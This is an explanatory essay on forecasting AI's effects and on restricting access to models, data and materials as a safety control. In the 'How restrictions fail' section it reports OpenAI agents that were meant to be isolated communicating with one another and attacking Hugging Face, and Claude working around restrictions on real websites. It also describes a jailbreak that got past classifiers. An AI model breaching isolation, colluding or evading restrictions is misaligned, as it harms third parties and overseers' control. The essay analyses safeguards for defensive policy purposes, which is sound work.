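Imas and colleagues say that their scenarios are not forecasts. Their model assumes that anyone can enter a market and that firms reorganise at once, so it leaves out most access limits. It does suggest that new firms could avoid one of them, since a firm made up of AI agents wouldn't have to persuade existing staff to change how they work. Such a firm would still need customers and, in many industries, a licence and somebody who is legally responsible.

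AI agents still seem to coordinate poorly. Among the studies that Imas and colleagues cite, one found that teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and another found that adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Both studies date from 2025, but as late as September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. In an online summary of the paper, Imas recommends tracking coordination more closely and expects AI to affect wages before employment. In the example, AI that only matches the average person cuts specialists' pay by 30 percent and coordinators' pay by 46 percent, while everyone keeps a job.

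### A procedure for making a forecast

A forecaster can start by choosing a countable effect, such as new drugs approved each year, and listing every step that leads to it. They can then ask how long each step takes now, whether agents can do it, and what stops them if they can't. The table splits the twelve years of the drug example into four steps, again with illustrative figures.

| Step | Time now | Open to agents? | Observation that would change the estimate |
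|---|---|---|---|
| Find a candidate | 4 years | Mostly, given records and laboratory tests | More AI-designed candidates succeed in their first human trials |
| Small trials | 2 years | Planning and analysis only | A regulator accepts predictions in place of some tests |
| Large trials | 5 years | Recruitment and analysis, but patients still need time to respond | Newly started trials finish sooner than older ones did |
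| Regulatory review | 1 year | Drafting and reading, if the regulator allows it | Decisions come faster after companies apply |

The total time is the sum of the steps that happen in sequence, counting only the longest of any that run in parallel. Large trials are the slowest step here. The drug would still need five years if every other step became instant, so the forecaster should put most effort into estimating how long the trials will take.

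The forecaster can then attach probabilities. Suppose they think there is a 25 percent chance that trials and review will take half as long. With almost instant discovery, the drug then has a 75 percent chance of taking about eight years and a 25 percent chance of taking about four. The average is seven years, but neither outcome takes seven, so reporting both is better than reporting the average. The same applies to any effect that depends on a yes-or-no decision, such as a change in the law.

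Even when institutions are slow, forecasts need a separate estimate of when the capability will arrive. If agents that can do the discovery arrive in 2040 instead of 2030, the drug comes in about 2048 instead of 2038. That ten-year delay is longer than the eight years that the most radical reform of trials and review could save.

Forecasters should write down in advance which observations would change which estimate. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it can do neither by then, that would be a reason to push back the dates for general capabilities. If AI companies kept improving their models just as fast after their supply of chips stopped growing, that would support Patel's view of the pace. Falling wages in an occupation with steady employment would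 suggest that AI had begun to affect it, although wages also fall for other reasons.

Even an impressive new mathematical proof should hardly change the estimate for large clinical trials. Annual drug approvals are also a poor early sign of change, because most drugs approved in 2030 will have entered trials around 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A change would show up years earlier in the number and quality of drug candidates now entering trials.

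## Can restricting access serve as a safety control?

A hospital that withholds its records can delay a new drug by two years without making any AI agent less capable. Governments and AI companies similarly hope to hold back attacks by withholding the models, findings, data, materials or permissions that an attacker would need. They reason that if an agent's impact depends on its access, restricting that access should reduce the harm.

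Restricting access to a resource limits harm only if an attacker needs that resource and can't find a good substitute. A drug developer may have no alternative to one hospital's records, but a hacker who can't use the best AI model can use the second best. Withholding the best model then prevents only the extra harm the hacker would have done with it, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

### What companies and governments can withhold

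Developers often start by restricting who may use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that look dangerous. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that only trusted testers would at first get the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

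The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000* (2026) reports a test of such safeguards on 50 cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. The classifiers blocked every task at the first prompt for users without special approval, and 46 tasks for users approved for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Because the model was the same each time, the difference between completing 34 tasks and completing none came from the user's level of access.

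A real attacker would also try to trick the classifiers with unusual prompts, a technique called jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. The company therefore sets Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers then usually unlocks something harmless.

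A company can also restrict access to a model's discoveries. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that uses different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

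Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without giving attackers a target. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI was getting good at breaking codes at an ideal time, because the world is still moving to new cryptographic standards and can test them first.

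It is too early to know how well the December secrecy works. Other researchers now know there are weaknesses to look for. Two companies found some separately within months, so a third company with a similar model might too. The two have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Secrecy also makes the danger harder to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

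Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a proposal published in *Science* in 2026, would keep most biological data open but restrict a narrow class of new data that could teach models what makes a pathogen dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models did no worse on other subjects, and they resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. But they could still use that material when somebody included it in a prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit.

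Physical materials are harder to copy than text. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Better AI can weaken this screening. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening covers only orders placed with companies that do it.

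Finally, firms can limit an agent's tools and permissions. An agent that can read a bank's records but not change them has no direct way to move money. Outsiders know little about how well such limits work in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety.

These limits can also fail if the software that enforces them has flaws. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that a security firm found dozens of flaws in programs that use the Model Context Protocol to connect agents to other software. Many were still unfixed in late November.

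### Do attackers face the same limits?

Harmful projects often need the same models and knowledge as useful ones, but much less cooperation. An attacker needs no regulator's approval, doesn't have to persuade staff to change how they work, and can use a method that fails nine times in ten. Slow adoption by institutions therefore delays many of AI's benefits while hardly restraining attacks. But attackers have to avoid detection, so they can't openly hire specialists or ask a supplier for advice.

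Exploiting a software flaw takes fewer steps than fixing it. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw, such as a mistake that lets a stranger read private files. The attacker then has to write code that exploits it. The defender has to confirm the flaw is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to write and test a repair, and every user has to install it.

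In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected technology and security firms access to an early version of Mythos to strengthen their defences, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*). Under the programme, Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and lists the results in a public ledger. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

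VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the record "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's dashboard gives a better figure because it includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to a report. The table combines these counts with earlier ones from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

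| Open-source flaws | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |

Even by the more favourable count, Anthropic's models found 57 possible flaws for each one that maintainers repaired.

Most of the findings had not reached maintainers, so maintainers are not the only bottleneck. Anthropic had reported only about 5,100 of the 38,000, and it describes human checking as the step that limits the pace. Outside security firms had checked about 6,400 and judged 94 percent of them genuine.

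Among flaws whose severity both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from a later Anthropic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. A more accurate model would waste less of maintainers' time, so the model's limited ability is part of this bottleneck.

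Companies fix software faster when they employ the people who wrote it. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Techzine reports that businesses using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source figures therefore show how slow repair can be when nobody is paid to do it, and they probably overstate the problem for large software companies.

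Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the number recorded had passed 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to AI. If AI had also made the typical flaw much easier to exploit, the share should have risen.

But when the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles, to roughly 1,400 instead of 700. The 2026 figure may also grow, since attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after its publication.

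Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, whereas we would expect about six at the overall exploitation rate. This is mildly encouraging, but the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. We can also infer little from it about the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't published, which attackers might discover for themselves.

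In biology, attackers face many of the physical obstacles that slow scientists. Even with good instructions, they need materials, equipment and practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

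*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI helps with such practical work. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models were much weaker than those of late 2026. Still, the result suggests that a lack of information was not the novices' main problem. A government laboratory with skilled staff would have less trouble with the practical work, so AI advice might help it more.

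The physical obstacles that make a biological attack harder to carry out also slow defence and recovery. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and be manufactured.

### How restrictions fail

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Its maker can't take it back or see who is using it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading models, so restricting access to a leading model withholds its abilities only until open-weight models catch up.

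For some tasks, weaker models are already good enough. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that outside specialists also argued that such abilities were available in other models.

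Agents can also gain access that nobody has given them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

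In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal.

Rules about which customers may use a model could not have prevented these incidents, because the developers themselves were running the agents. Both companies responded by reducing their agents' access. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's strongest models continually test this containment. Repeated testing makes sense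 because a more capable model is more likely to find a way past barriers that contained earlier ones.

The law leaves most decisions about internal use to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. For catastrophic risks from internal use, it mainly requires developers to assess the risks and send summaries to the state, and it doesn't limit what an agent may do inside the company.

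From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains. Audits may reveal poor internal controls before they cause harm, whereas incident reports come afterwards. But neither law requires developers to get permission before using a powerful model internally.

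### What restrictions cost

A classifier can't determine a user's intentions, so it blocks some useful work along with harmful work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Biologists and security researchers presumably encountered them much more often.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. The company therefore came to judge that most of the original blocks were not worth the false alarms they caused. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where useful research most resembles preparation for an attack. As a result, a virologist working on a vaccine loses more from the remaining restrictions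 than most other biologists do.

Restrictions can also slow defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it responded to the June export controls by suspending both models for everyone, including defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

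The disputed ability was writing a "proof of concept", a short demonstration that a flaw is real. Maintainers want one because it saves them hours of checking, but attackers can build on it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that no fix could remove this ability without making the model less useful to defenders.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security*, reports that government researchers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", and that the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

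Restricting access also gives whoever controls it power over everyone who needs it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the early version of Mythos, and by June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company without access may lose customers to a competitor that has it. AI companies keep access to their own strongest models, which they use for research. In cryptography, two companies and the officials they consult know which systems are weak, while the people who depend on those systems do not.

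Anthropic has tried to reduce these drawbacks by offering more levels of access. It says independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the level meant for defensive work. Anyone has been able to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code since its release in September. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the company has also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws. Maintainers are also short of time, so the credits will help most where Claude's repairs are good enough to check quickly.

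These measures do less to limit the concentration of power, because Anthropic still decides who qualifies. A public body could set the criteria and hear appeals from applicants a company has rejected. Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and gives defenders more certainty about access. But public control also has dangers, because a government can cut off defenders overnight, as happened in June.

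### When a restriction lasts only months

Staged access has so far delayed the general release of models by months at most. In April 2026, Anthropic considered existing safeguards too weak for a general release of a Mythos-class model. Less than three months later, it released one to the public with new safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

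A short delay can still prevent harm if defenders use it. Suppose defenders get a model some months before attackers get one as good, and start repairs at once. Their systems are then exposed for

exposure = repair time − head start,

or not at all if the repairs take less time than the head start. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Time needed for repairs | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with a six-month head start |
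|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 9 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 3 years | 36 months | 30 months |

Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can use it. Six months is enough to fully protect a company that can finish its repairs in two, but does little for a hospital that needs three years to replace old equipment. If the restriction also keeps defenders from using the model, they don't start repairs early and the delay doesn't help them.

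Cryptography is among the slower defences to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will probably need longer. If any of the undisclosed weaknesses let someone decrypt stored messages, no head start would protect messages an adversary had already copied.

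Temporarily restricting access to each new model could make software safer even after the restrictions end. A new model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and a restriction could let defenders use it first. The flaws they repair usually stay repaired. This benefit depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries, and in open-source software repairs are far behind. Paying people to check reports and write repairs may therefore do more for safety than holding a model back for another month.

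Temporary restrictions on models achieve less in biology, because a few months would rarely be enough to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Controls on physical materials could last longer, because an attacker with a better open-weight model would still need DNA. These controls would weaken if laboratories could make long stretches of DNA on their own machines, unless manufacturers built screening into the machines.
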